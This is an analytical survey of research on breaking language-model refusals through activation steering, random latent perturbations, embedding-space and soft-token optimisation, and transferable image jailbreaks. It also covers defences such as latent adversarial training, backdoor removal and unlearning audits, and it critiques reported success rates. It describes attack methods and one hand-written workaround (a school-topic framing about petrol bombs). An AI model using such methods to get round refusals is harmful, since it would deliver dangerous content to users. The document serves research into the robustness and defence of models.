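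Across 1,000 random vectors at the middle layer, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response 4.6% of the time with c = 0.75, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 3.8% of the time with c = 0.5. Llama's rate was 13% for requests involving fraud or deception but 0.1% for sexual content. The paper summarises the results as an increase from 0% to 1–13%.

The first version of the paper gave a range of 2–27%, and the main text of the revised version does not explain the change. The revised text also reports that 353 of 1,000 sparse-autoencoder directions produced harmful responses to at least five requests, but a figure caption gives 668. The caption may be left over from the first version. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but this does not affect the finding that random steering sometimes breaks refusal.

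The paper's 1,000 sparse-autoencoder directions broke refusals at an average rate of 4.6%. Of these directions, 817 broke at least one refusal, which sounds worse than it is because each was tried on 100 requests. If successes had been spread evenly and independently, about 99% of the directions would have broken at least one refusal. The observed figure was about 82%, so successes were concentrated in particular directions and requests. The most effective direction, which represented modal verbs, worked on 35 of the 100 requests.

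Random vectors become much more dangerous when someone selects the ones that work. Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random vectors that had each made a model comply with the same request for bomb-making instructions. They then applied the average to the other 99 requests, with c set to maximise compliance with the first. In Falcon3-7B, harmful compliance rose from 5.7% with ordinary random vectors to 63.4% with the average. The mean increase across models was fourfold, although the method reduced compliance in Qwen2.5-32B.

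This may work because averaging mostly cancels whatever the vectors don't share. Twenty unrelated vectors of length 1 have an average of length about 1/√20, or 0.22. If the successful vectors share a slight tendency in one direction, that part does not cancel, and rescaling the average to length 1 makes it about 4.5 times as large. An attacker can therefore find a harmful direction by trial and error, without access to the model's weights.

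### The Activation Steering Attack

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, reported far higher rates for random changes. Their Activation Steering Attack draws a random vector δ, rescales it, and adds the result to a hidden state at one layer before the model generates each token:

δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) · (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ)

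Here h is the hidden state, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a vector's coordinates. The formula gives δ′ the same mean and standard deviation as h. The squared length of any vector with d coordinates is d(μ² + σ²), so δ′ is also exactly as long as h. A perturbation that large is not minor, although the abstract describes such changes as "minor latent shifts".

The next table converts perturbation lengths into angles, treating the added vector as perpendicular to the hidden state, as random noise nearly is.

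| Added length ÷ hidden-state length | Angle | Cosine with original | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14° | 0.97 | Smallest setting in Korznikov and colleagues |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.89 | Their main test of Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B |
| 0.75 | 37° | 0.80 | Their main test of Llama-3.1-8B |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | Gu and colleagues |
| 2 | 63° | 0.45 | Largest setting in Korznikov and colleagues |

The rescaling is useful because, without it, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every model, regardless of the length of the hidden states. Gu and colleagues found that this unscaled noise barely affected the fluency of Qwen models but made Llama's output degenerate. This may be because Llama's hidden states are much shorter, which would make the same noise far larger in proportion.

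The headline rate also depends on an unusual way of counting. The researchers attacked each of 100 harmful requests once at every layer, and counted it as a success if any of these attacks produced a harmful response. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, so they made 32 attempts per request.

| Model | Success at any layer | Success at the best single layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96% | 41% |
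| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 89% | 45% |

Even the single-layer rates somewhat overstate the attack's success, because the researchers picked the best layer from the same results. The rates also vary with the random seed. Llama's best-layer rate was 42%, 56% and 65% across three seeds.

Repeated attempts also magnify the effect of the judge's mistakes. The judge, a language model that labelled the responses, agreed with human annotators 79% of the time. If it wrongly labelled 5% of safe responses as harmful, independently at each layer, about 81% of requests would count as successes at some layer even if the attack never worked. The actual false-alarm rate is probably lower on clean refusals, since the judge found very few harmful responses from the undisturbed Instruct models, but it may be higher on the garbled text that perturbations can cause.

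The rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 4.6% in Korznikov and colleagues' study and at least 41% in Gu and colleagues'. The larger perturbation in the second study probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because compliance with the bomb-making request reached only 18% when Korznikov and colleagues added vectors twice as long as the average hidden state (c = 2). They averaged over 1,000 vectors at a fixed layer, while Gu and colleagues chose the best of 32 layers. The studies also used different requests and judges, and Gu and colleagues left the prompt tokens largely undisturbed, which may have helped the model stay on topic.

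A second version of the attack calculates which direction of change to the hidden state would make a compliant opening more likely, then applies the same rescaling. At the best layer, this raised the success rate from 41% to 82% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 45% to 74% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The perturbation was no larger than before, so the increase came from its direction.

The conference version of the work, *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), focuses more on where the failures occur. Some requests are vulnerable at many layers, and the most vulnerable layer moves after training meant to make the model more robust. A defence that protects only that layer may therefore just move the vulnerability to another layer.

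### Is refusal unusually fragile?

With c = 0.75, random steering reduced Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than 1%. The same steering produced harmful responses to 4.6% of harmful requests. The two percentages are not comparable, so we can't conclude from them that refusal is less stable than knowledge.

Harmful compliance starts at 0%, so every change in the judge's verdict increases it. Accuracy is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. If steering makes 5% of the answers wrong and corrects another 4.5%, accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, although nearly one answer in ten has changed. Some random vectors probably strengthen refusal, but the compliance rate can't measure this when the model already refuses every request.

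The length of the output also matters. Steering acts on every token, and a harmful response is a long text, while a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter. Gu and colleagues found that the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed predictions grew with each token, and that success rates rose with the length of the response. A small early change can also change the rest of the response. This would apply to any choice a model makes in its first few words, such as which language to answer in.

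The models' responses give better evidence of fragility. Judges in both studies were told to treat nonsense as safe, so an attack counted as a success only if the model stopped refusing while its answer stayed fluent and relevant. In those cases, refusal failed before fluency and relevance did. Gu and colleagues also compared Instruct models with their base versions, which have not had the same safety training. Before the attack, the Instruct models gave harmful responses much less often, but the attack removed most of the difference. The perturbation seems to undo much of what safety training added while leaving the ability to answer largely intact.

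These results show that refusal can fail before general ability does, but not that refusal is more fragile than other learned choices of the same kind. A fair test of that would apply the same vectors to harmful and harmless requests and count every response that switched between refusing and complying, in either direction.

### The safety cost of steering vectors

Steering normally uses a meaningful direction, and it can have large side effects on refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that a vector meant to make models more compliant with ordinary requests also made them refuse fewer harmful ones. A vector that only encouraged answers in JSON, a data format, had a weaker version of the same effect.

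In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards behaviours such as sycophancy and combined the steering with simple jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusal. Depending on the behaviour, the attack success rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. They looked for the cause of these changes in the refusal direction, which is the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones.

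Vectors generally made attacks more successful if they pointed away from the refusal direction and less successful if they pointed towards it. For a jailbreak that dictates the first sentence of the answer, the cosine between the vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in attack success in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B.

To test whether the overlap with the refusal direction caused the damage, the researchers subtracted the overlapping part from the vector. This typically reduced the effect on attack success by only 15–25%. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, and that later layers may recreate the removed part. The cosine can still be a good predictor if vectors that oppose the standard refusal direction also tend to oppose the others.

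Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore used optimisation to search, for each steering vector, for a single direction whose removal restores refusal of harmful requests. They limited how much the vector's intended effect could weaken and how many harmless requests the model could refuse. They tested three behaviours (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) under seven conditions, six of them jailbreaks.

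| Average attack success rate | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Optimised direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The intended effect of the repaired vectors averaged 105%, 88% and 113% of the original for the three models, in the order of the table. False refusals rose by at most about four percentage points on harmless prompts that look harmful. The harmful part of a steering vector can therefore be largely separated from the useful part.

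Calling the harmful component "separable" needs a qualification, because both Qwen models became safer with the repaired vectors than they had been without any steering. Removing a harmful component can at best return a model to its original level of safety, so the repaired vectors must also strengthen refusal. The optimisation rewards stronger refusal whenever its limits allow. The method also has to find a new direction for each vector. When Li and Kasneci averaged the directions for the three behaviours and removed the result from a sycophancy vector, the increase in attack success fell only from 10.6 to 4.7 percentage points.

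The Llama results show that the direction in which hidden states move affects refusal even when the distance is the same. Under AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak, steering at 1.5 times the normal strength raised the attack success rate by 29.9 points, and steering equally far the opposite way raised it by 23.6. The method rescales each repaired vector to its original length, so the repaired vectors moved the hidden states just as far, but they raised the rate by only 1.7 and 0.0 points.

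## What can an attacker do by changing embeddings directly?

Random changes to a hidden state sometimes break refusal, but an attacker with access to a model's weights can calculate which change to make. In an embedding-space attack, the attacker uses numerical optimisation to find input vectors that make the model produce a chosen kind of output, usually an answer to a request it would otherwise refuse. When any vector is allowed, these attacks almost always get the model to start complying. They are a better test of output stability when the vectors must stay close to those of a real prompt.

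### An optimisation problem

An embedding-space attack reduces a loss, as training does, but the attacker adjusts the input while the weights stay fixed. Let v be the vectors of the prompt and y a text that the attacker wants the model to produce. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

minimise −log P(y | v + δ), subject to |δ| ≤ r

P is the probability the model assigns to y given the altered vectors, so the loss is low when the model is likely to produce y. The attacker can calculate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest, and move the input the opposite way.

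The target y is usually an opening sentence that agrees to the request. Schwinn and colleagues (2023) noted that a model that has started to comply is likely to continue. But it may also go off topic or refuse after all, so producing y does not guarantee a harmful answer.

The limit r determines what a successful attack shows. If r is small, success means that output stability fails close to v. If there is no limit, v + δ need not resemble any text, and success shows only that some input makes the model produce y. Some attackers replace the limit with a penalty, λ|δ|², which discourages long moves but does not forbid them. Others leave the prompt's vectors unchanged and add extra vectors, called soft tokens, which need not be close to any token's embedding.

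### Attacks without a limit

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) added soft tokens of unrestricted size to harmful requests to test models' worst-case behaviour. They attacked Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and LlamaGuard-7B. When they optimised a separate attack for each request, the success rate was at least 99.4% on Vicuna and 100% on the others.

These rates are cumulative, so a request counted as broken if any vector tried during the optimisation produced an answer without a refusal phrase. When the researchers counted only the first answer that began with the target sentence, the rate for Llama-2 was 68.5%.

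The attack also took little compute, needing nine optimisation steps on average to get an agreeable opening. Schwinn and colleagues describe this as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable searches over ordinary tokens. A single set of soft tokens, optimised on a quarter of the requests, reached a success rate of 93.6% on the rest. Fine-tuning Llama-2 to remove its refusals reached 88.8% and needed more memory.

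Later studies evaluated the full answers and found lower success rates for the same attack. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Poisoning*, measured 74% on Llama-2. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, measured 49% on Llama-2 and 18% on Llama-3.2-3B. They counted an answer as harmful only if two language models both classified it as harmful. About 83% of the Llama-3.2-3B answers contained no refusal phrase, but most of those were not judged harmful.

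### Unlearned facts and random strings

Schwinn and colleagues also attacked models after unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. One was a version of Llama-2 trained to forget Harry Potter. The original Llama-2 correctly answered 19 of 55 questions about the books, and the unlearned version answered 2. The best embedding-space attack recovered 17 correct answers.

Repeated attempts explain much of this recovery. The attack counted as successful if any of its many answers was right, while the original model had one try per question. Sampling 100 answers per question from the unlearned model, without an attack, recovered about 15. The knowledge was still in the model, and extracting it hardly required embedding-space access.

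Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) raised a more basic objection in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They optimised soft tokens to make Llama-2 produce specific facts about fictional authors, and counted how many tokens this took. The attack needed an average of 3.07 tokens when the model had never seen the facts, 2.95 when it had been trained on them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning, depending on which of seven methods was used. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the attack could not distinguish a model trained on the facts from one that had never seen them.

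Optimised soft tokens have even made models produce strings of random characters. One soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for over 400. A string of 150 characters, each drawn from 94 possibilities, contains about 983 bits of information. A token from Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so specifying every such string would take prompts of up to 66 ordinary tokens. A soft token is a list of 4,096 numbers, which is ample room for the optimisation to encode the whole string, so the model only has to decode it.

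This objection applies less to the Harry Potter test, because Schwinn and colleagues left the answer out of the target. They optimised only for an affirmative opening, so the facts had to come from the model or from lucky guesses. Such an audit is informative only if the target leaves out the answer and the auditor runs the same attack on a model that never learned the answer.

### Staying close to the prompt

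Li and colleagues changed the vectors of the request itself and penalised their distance from the originals. When they compared each altered vector with the whole token table, the most similar token was always the original one, so converting the vectors back into text gave the same prompt.

The attack nevertheless produced harmful answers to 72–79% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard collection, on four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. It succeeded on 38–50% of the requests in another collection, HarmBench. Some requests were much harder than others, since the attack failed on all four models for 36% of those in HarmBench.

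These results show that a model's output can change even when the nearest text stays the same. The model refuses the original prompt but complies with altered vectors whose nearest tokens spell out that same prompt. A rule that gives each vector the meaning of its nearest text would assign both inputs the same meaning.

But an embedding can change a lot and still have the same nearest token. Suppose a toy vocabulary has 32,000 unit vectors pointing in random directions in 4,096 dimensions. If we add random noise five times as long as one of these vectors, the result has a cosine of only about 0.20 with the original. The most similar of the other tokens reaches about 0.06, so the original is still the nearest by a wide margin. Real token vectors are more crowded, and an optimised perturbation is not random, but the nearest-token test is still lenient because it depends only on which token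 is nearest, not on how near it is. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) likewise reports perturbations that substantially changed the vectors without changing the recovered tokens.

About 19% of the answers in Li and colleagues' experiments neither refused nor complied. In one, Llama-2 answered a request about a bomb with a list that included flour, salt and baking powder. The altered vectors therefore usually but not always kept the topic of the request.

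### From refusal to loss of meaning

Yuan and colleagues gave Llama-2 ten harmful requests, adding the same number to one coordinate of every token embedding and gradually increasing that number. The model refused at first. As the number grew, it gave a mixture of harmful answers and answers that only partly addressed the request, then unrelated answers, and finally gibberish. The same order appeared when they subtracted the number instead, and when they changed other coordinates.

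Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation*, found a similar sequence of effects when they changed embeddings along a direction chosen for its meaning. They collected 50 words that made Llama-2 refuse a request and 50 that did not, and used them to estimate a "toxicity" component of each word's embedding. As they reduced this component, the model's refusals softened, then gave way to harmful answers, and eventually to answers about something else. When they reduced it too far, the model treated "bomb" as "Bombay" and described a brand of gin.

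The attack works only if the model stops refusing before the meaning of the request changes. If the meaning changed first, the model would answer a different question. The attack therefore exploits both a failure of output stability and a form of neighbour agreement, since the nearby vectors still represent the same request, judging by the model's answers. It stops working when that agreement ends, as at "Bombay", which resembles "bomb" in spelling but not in meaning.

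This also suggests that a defence against small perturbations would only have to keep the model refusing until the perturbation is large enough to destroy the request's meaning. No perturbation size would then produce harmful answers, even if the model's behaviour changed at larger distances.

The evidence for the order is better than the evidence about distances. Yuan and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible, but they report their size as an absolute change to one coordinate, not relative to the vector's length. The next table gives the average size of the changes that produced harmful answers in their main attack, which altered only the embeddings of the words that made a request dangerous.

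| Model | With random sampling | Without random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.35 | 17.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.51 | 41.37 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.22 | 21.17 |
| Gemma-7B | 45.48 | 15.54 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 1.36 |

If a token vector had length 1, changing one coordinate by 2.35 would typically reduce its cosine similarity to the original vector to about 0.39. Such a change is imperceptible only in the sense that users never see the vectors.

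Random sampling may also account for some of the successes, because it lets a model answer the same input differently each time. Yuan and colleagues' attack succeeded on 96% of requests but needed 42 attempts per request on average. A model that complied by chance in 2% of attempts would have a 57% chance of complying at least once in 42 attempts. The hundredfold difference between the two figures for Vicuna fits this explanation, although the averages cover only successful attacks and so may come from different requests. Running the same number of attempts without perturbation would help separate the effects of sampling and perturbation.

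### Who can supply the vectors

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run these attacks, but they can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing. The main advantage of an embedding-space attack is therefore that it takes little compute. The vectors do not transfer directly to other models because each model has its own embedding space, as Schwinn and colleagues pointed out in 2023.

Anyone who controls the software that runs a model can change the embeddings as they pass from the token table to the first layer. Yuan and colleagues imagine an attacker who publishes a copy of an open model with code added to do this. A scan of the weights would not detect the code. The threat is real but narrow, because the code matters only when a user sends a harmful request that the attacker has prepared for. An attacker who can run code on someone else's server could also do more serious damage.

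Some servers accept vectors from their users. vLLM, a widely used serving program, has this feature, and its documentation, *prompt embeds*, warns, "Only enable this flag for trusted users!" because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program. It does not give the possibility that vectors may break refusal as a reason. NVIDIA's guide *Prompt Embeddings* describes the same option. In both cases, the operator has to switch the feature on.

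Most commercial services accept only text. *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that they should also accept vectors. In its experiment on a sentiment task, optimised vectors kept improving with more training data, while optimised text prompts soon stopped improving. The paper also argues that accepting vectors need not fundamentally increase the risk of model leakage if users cannot see the weights or gradients.

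Misuse is a separate risk from leakage. A text filter has nothing to check if the user sends vectors, and converting the vectors to their nearest tokens would not have exposed Li and colleagues' attack. If the service runs an open model, a user can also optimise the vectors on a private copy first. Hiding the gradients therefore protects only models whose weights are secret, and even then only partly, because some methods optimise vectors using only the model's outputs.

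### Images and audio

Many commercial models already accept images and sound, which are nearly continuous inputs. A vision-language model uses an encoder to turn an image into vectors, which the language model processes along with the text. The sender can change these vectors only by changing pixels, but each pixel typically has 256 levels per colour, so the changes can be very small.

An attacker who alters images therefore does not have to find suitable words. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that calculates gradients through the image encoder alone, which takes less computation than using the whole model. It concludes that current vision-language models remain vulnerable. One image might affect every model that uses the same encoder, but the paper leaves transfer between model designs to future work.

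Outsiders cannot calculate a commercial model's gradients, so an attacker has to optimise the image on an open model and hope that it transfers to the commercial one. According to *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), earlier images transferred poorly because they exploited peculiarities of a single model. The paper's method restricts the patterns allowed in the image and optimises for a target meaning instead of an exact text. The resulting images worked across models and harmful requests. Later that year, *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) presented highly transferable attacks on frontier models that require no access to the models' internals.

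The size of the perturbation matters less here than in early work on adversarial images. A user who wants a harmful answer can send an image that looks like static. The change has to be faint only if the attacker wants someone else to give the image to a model without noticing anything odd.

### From vectors back to words

An attacker who can send only text has to turn the optimised vectors into tokens. Replacing each vector with the nearest token embedding is the obvious method, but it usually ruins the attack. Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, tested this method on 200 harmful requests. They compared vectors optimised without a limit, as in *Soft Prompt Threats*, with vectors that a penalty kept close to the average token embedding. They also tested a direct search over tokens. In the table, the lower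 figure in each range counts only considerably harmful answers, and the higher figure also includes moderately harmful ones.

| Model | No limit, then nearest tokens | Penalty, then nearest tokens | Direct token search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5–6% | 31.5–38% | 10–13.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14–19% | 48–63% | 21–25.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 13–19.5% | 45.5–54.5% | 45.5–47.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.5–30% | 60.5–67% | 45–49.5% |
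| MPT-7B | 17–20.5% | 42–52% | 42–43% |

The unlimited attack loses so much because its vectors can end up far from every token, so replacing one with even the nearest token is a large perturbation. The conversion also discards most of the information, since each list of 4,096 numbers becomes one of 32,000 tokens. A penalty helps because most token embeddings lie near the average, so the vectors don't have to move as far to reach one.

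Li and colleagues' vectors are so close to the original tokens that converting them to text recovers the original request, which the model refuses. The conversion removes the differences that the attack depends on, so the attack is useless to someone who can send only text.

Direct token search uses gradients without leaving the vocabulary. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the embedding of one token in the prompt. The effect of replacing that token is then approximately

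change in loss ≈ g · (e_new − e_old)

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new tokens. This allows the attacker to rank the whole vocabulary after a single gradient calculation. The estimate is accurate only for small moves, and the distance between two tokens is usually not small, so the attacker still has to run the model on the most promising candidates. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) names discrete tokens as the main reason why reliable automated attacks on text are still difficult. The prompts that this kind of search finds also often look like nonsense to people.

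The extra work benefits the attacker, because text can be used on any model. Prompts that Jacob Chacko and colleagues optimised on Llama-2 produced considerably harmful answers from Mistral in 35% of cases and from Falcon in 8.5%.

### Differentiable but unstable

Smoothness can help an attacker or protect the model, depending on which property the word refers to. A differentiable loss has a gradient everywhere, which the attacker can use to choose which way to move an embedding. But if the model's output stays stable around a refused prompt, the attacker will find nothing harmful nearby.

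A function can have either property without the other. The S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−kx)) is differentiable for every value of k, but with k = 1,000 it rises from 0.01 to 0.99 while x changes by less than 0.01. Rounding to the nearest whole number is stable except at the halfway points, but its gradient is zero everywhere else, so a search can't use it to choose a direction.

Gradient searches work best when the gradient changes slowly, because each gradient then stays accurate over a longer step. This kind of smoothness limits the second derivative, whereas a Lipschitz constant limits the first. A linear score w · x has the same gradient everywhere, which makes it ideal for a search, but if w is long, a small change in x can change the score a lot. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* credits its success to a smoother loss landscape, which is the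 kind of smoothness that helps a search. The attacker gets this smoothness by choosing a different target, without changing the model.

A model can remain unstable even when its gradients are useless to an attacker. Yuan and colleagues' attack calculates no gradients and chooses each perturbation using only the model's response to the previous one. A defence that only disrupts gradients could therefore pass a gradient-based test while leaving the harmful vectors in place.

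## Does training against internal perturbations make a model more robust?

In latent adversarial training, developers search, as an attacker would, for changes to a model's hidden states that make it misbehave, then train it to behave well despite those changes. Models trained this way resist most automated attacks on text, even though the training includes no such attacks. But some attacks in ordinary language still succeed, and the models refuse harmless requests more often.

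### The training loop

The developer needs a set of harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and a set of harmless conversations. A round of training on one request has four steps:

1. The developer picks a layer and runs the request through the model up to that layer, which gives the hidden states h.
2. With the weights fixed, a gradient search looks for a perturbation δ, no longer than r, that makes the remaining layers more likely to produce the harmful answer.
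3. With δ fixed, the training changes the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
4. The same update includes a loss on the harmless conversations, because the model could otherwise succeed by refusing everything.

With θ for the weights, the whole objective is

min over θ of [ max over |δ| ≤ r of ( log P(harmful answer | h + δ) − log P(refusal | h + δ) ) + benign loss ]

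The inner maximisation finds the perturbation that most increases the loss (the attack), and the outer minimisation trains the model to reduce that loss (the defence). Suppose a model already gives the refusal with probability 0.9. The loss on the refusal, −log 0.9, is about 0.1, so more training on the unperturbed request changes the model little. If a perturbation cuts the probability to 0.1, the loss rises to about 2.3, which gives training a larger error to correct.

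*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a typical configuration, with perturbations at the token embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24. Each perturbation gets 16 search steps and has a maximum length of 6.0. Hidden states usually grow longer from layer to layer, so a perturbation of length 6.0 is a larger relative change at the embeddings than at layer 24.

The method is meant for failures that are hard to find with text, such as backdoors. A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour someone has planted in a model so that it appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. If the trigger is five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 3 × 10²² possibilities, and wrong guesses don't help narrow the search. But the later layers must contain the computation that produces the planted behaviour, so some hidden states set it off. A gradient search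 may reach such a state without the trigger.

The search inside the model is also easier because it has more hidden states to choose from. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that real inputs cannot produce every possible hidden state.

### From word embeddings to hidden states

Adversarial training on embeddings began as a way to make models more accurate. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) perturbed word embeddings while training text classifiers to stabilise them on ordinary text. They did not present the method as a defence, since a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word. Several teams later applied the idea to BERT, an early transformer, and one of them explicitly aimed to make the model smoother around each embedding.

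Casper and colleagues moved the perturbations deeper into language models and used them to defend against unknown failures. Their untargeted attacks made the correct output less likely without aiming for a particular bad one. In one experiment, they planted eight trojans in Llama-2-7B-chat, then trained it further on clean data while perturbing either the embeddings or the hidden states at layer 4 of 32. Perturbing hidden states removed the trojans more effectively with one dataset, but perturbing embeddings worked better on the same trojans with another.

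In some configurations, either kind of training entrenched the trojans. Random perturbations sometimes entrenched them too, so searching for a harmful direction was not the only cause. Casper and colleagues found the size of a perturbation hard to interpret and had no principled way to choose it. They did not test jailbreaks.

### Results from 2024: jailbreaks, backdoors and unlearning

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted by searching for perturbations that would elicit a specific harmful answer. They perturbed only the hidden states of the prompt's tokens, at four evenly spaced layers, and limited the perturbation's length separately at each layer.

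The next table gives their attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. The middle column shows refusal training without perturbations, and the last shows refusal training with perturbations to both the embeddings and the hidden states.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
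| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Gradient search over tokens (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient search over tokens (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The perturbations helped against every attack that refusal training had not already stopped. The table shows the combined effect of the two kinds of perturbation. The team separated their effects on Llama-2, where adding hidden-state perturbations gave the best average robustness. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

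The training took nine times as much compute as plain refusal training, while R2D2, an earlier method that generates text attacks during training, took more than 6,500 times as much. The team still found ways around the defence by hand, such as asking about the history of petrol bombs for a school topic and then asking how people make them.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's hidden states during training, on five models in which another team had planted backdoor triggers. Without knowing the triggers, they trained each model to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones, both with and without the perturbations. A separate model then scored the answers to prompts containing the trigger, giving safer answers higher scores. For one trigger, the score was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary training and 2.7 after latent adversarial training.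 For another, the corresponding scores were −10.1, −4.3 and 2.5. On prompts without the trigger, the models scored about as well after latent adversarial training as after ordinary training.

The results for unlearning were more limited. Zephyr-7B scored 62.5% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. A standard unlearning method reduced this to 37.4%, and adding latent perturbations reduced it to 26.9%. The researchers then retrained both models on just two examples, up to 20 times. The first model's score rose to 63.0% and the second's to 55.4%. Most of the knowledge was still recoverable even though the second model had learned to withhold it under perturbation, so resistance to changes in hidden states does not imply resistance to changes in weights.

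These figures are out of date, because all the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and later attacks are stronger. The judge was also unreliable. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it marked as successful may have failed.

### Perturbing only the input embeddings

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) used the same loop but perturbed only the token embeddings. They called this continuous adversarial training. One perturbation took 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for one of R2D2's text attacks.

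They set r to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average length of a token embedding. Two vectors of average length are within 0.1 times that length of each other only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.995. Few pairs of tokens are likely to be that similar, so the allowed region around a token usually contains no other token. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured this kind of gap in BERT-tiny, a very small model. The closest pair among its 30,522 tokens differed by 0.030 in the coordinate where they differed most, which is at least 15 times the size of the perturbations the paper studies.

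On five models, the training nevertheless increased average robustness to three text attacks, which replace or add whole tokens, although PAIR still often succeeded on Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning without perturbations brought no improvement, so the perturbations were essential. Xhonneux and colleagues also reported a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to embedding attacks and to GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only about four models.

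*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It derives an upper bound on a simplified transformer's error under input attacks, and the bound falls as the radius of the training perturbations grows. This supports larger perturbations in theory, but Xhonneux and colleagues found that a larger radius made Gemma less capable as well as more robust.

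The benefit does not extend to every kind of attack. *SecPO* (2026) is about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on fixed examples of injected text, attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time. For six versions trained with perturbed embeddings instead, the rate was 2.2% to 7.0%. This may be because the text examples already resembled the test attacks, which left little for the perturbations to add.

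### Other layers and other directions

Training against perturbations at one layer could leave the others vulnerable. Gu and colleagues collected 4,862 successful attacks using their Activation Steering Attack, which adds a random vector with the same norm as the hidden state, and used 60% of them for training. Their layer-wise adversarial patch training adds a random vector, rather than a worst-case one, at a layer where the attack had worked and trains the model to still give its original safe answer. They trained for only 20 steps, then mixed the new weights with the old ones to preserve the model's abilities.

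| Model | Success at most vulnerable layer, before → after | Most vulnerable layer, before → after | Maths accuracy (GSM8K), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60% → 28% | 9 → 7 | 76% → 75% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 36% → 13% | 14 → 19 | 91% → 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% → 30% | 17 → 14 | 82% → 79% |

Training moved the most vulnerable layer in all six models, including three base models. The success rate at the new layer was lower than it had been at the old one before training, so the vulnerability also shrank, though barely in Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on a second test, of common-sense questions, fell by at most five percentage points, but the team chose the mixing weights to ensure this.

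Training and testing used perturbations of the same relative length, so the results don't show how the models respond to longer ones. The training also covered only random directions, not the calculated ones that made the original attack far more effective.

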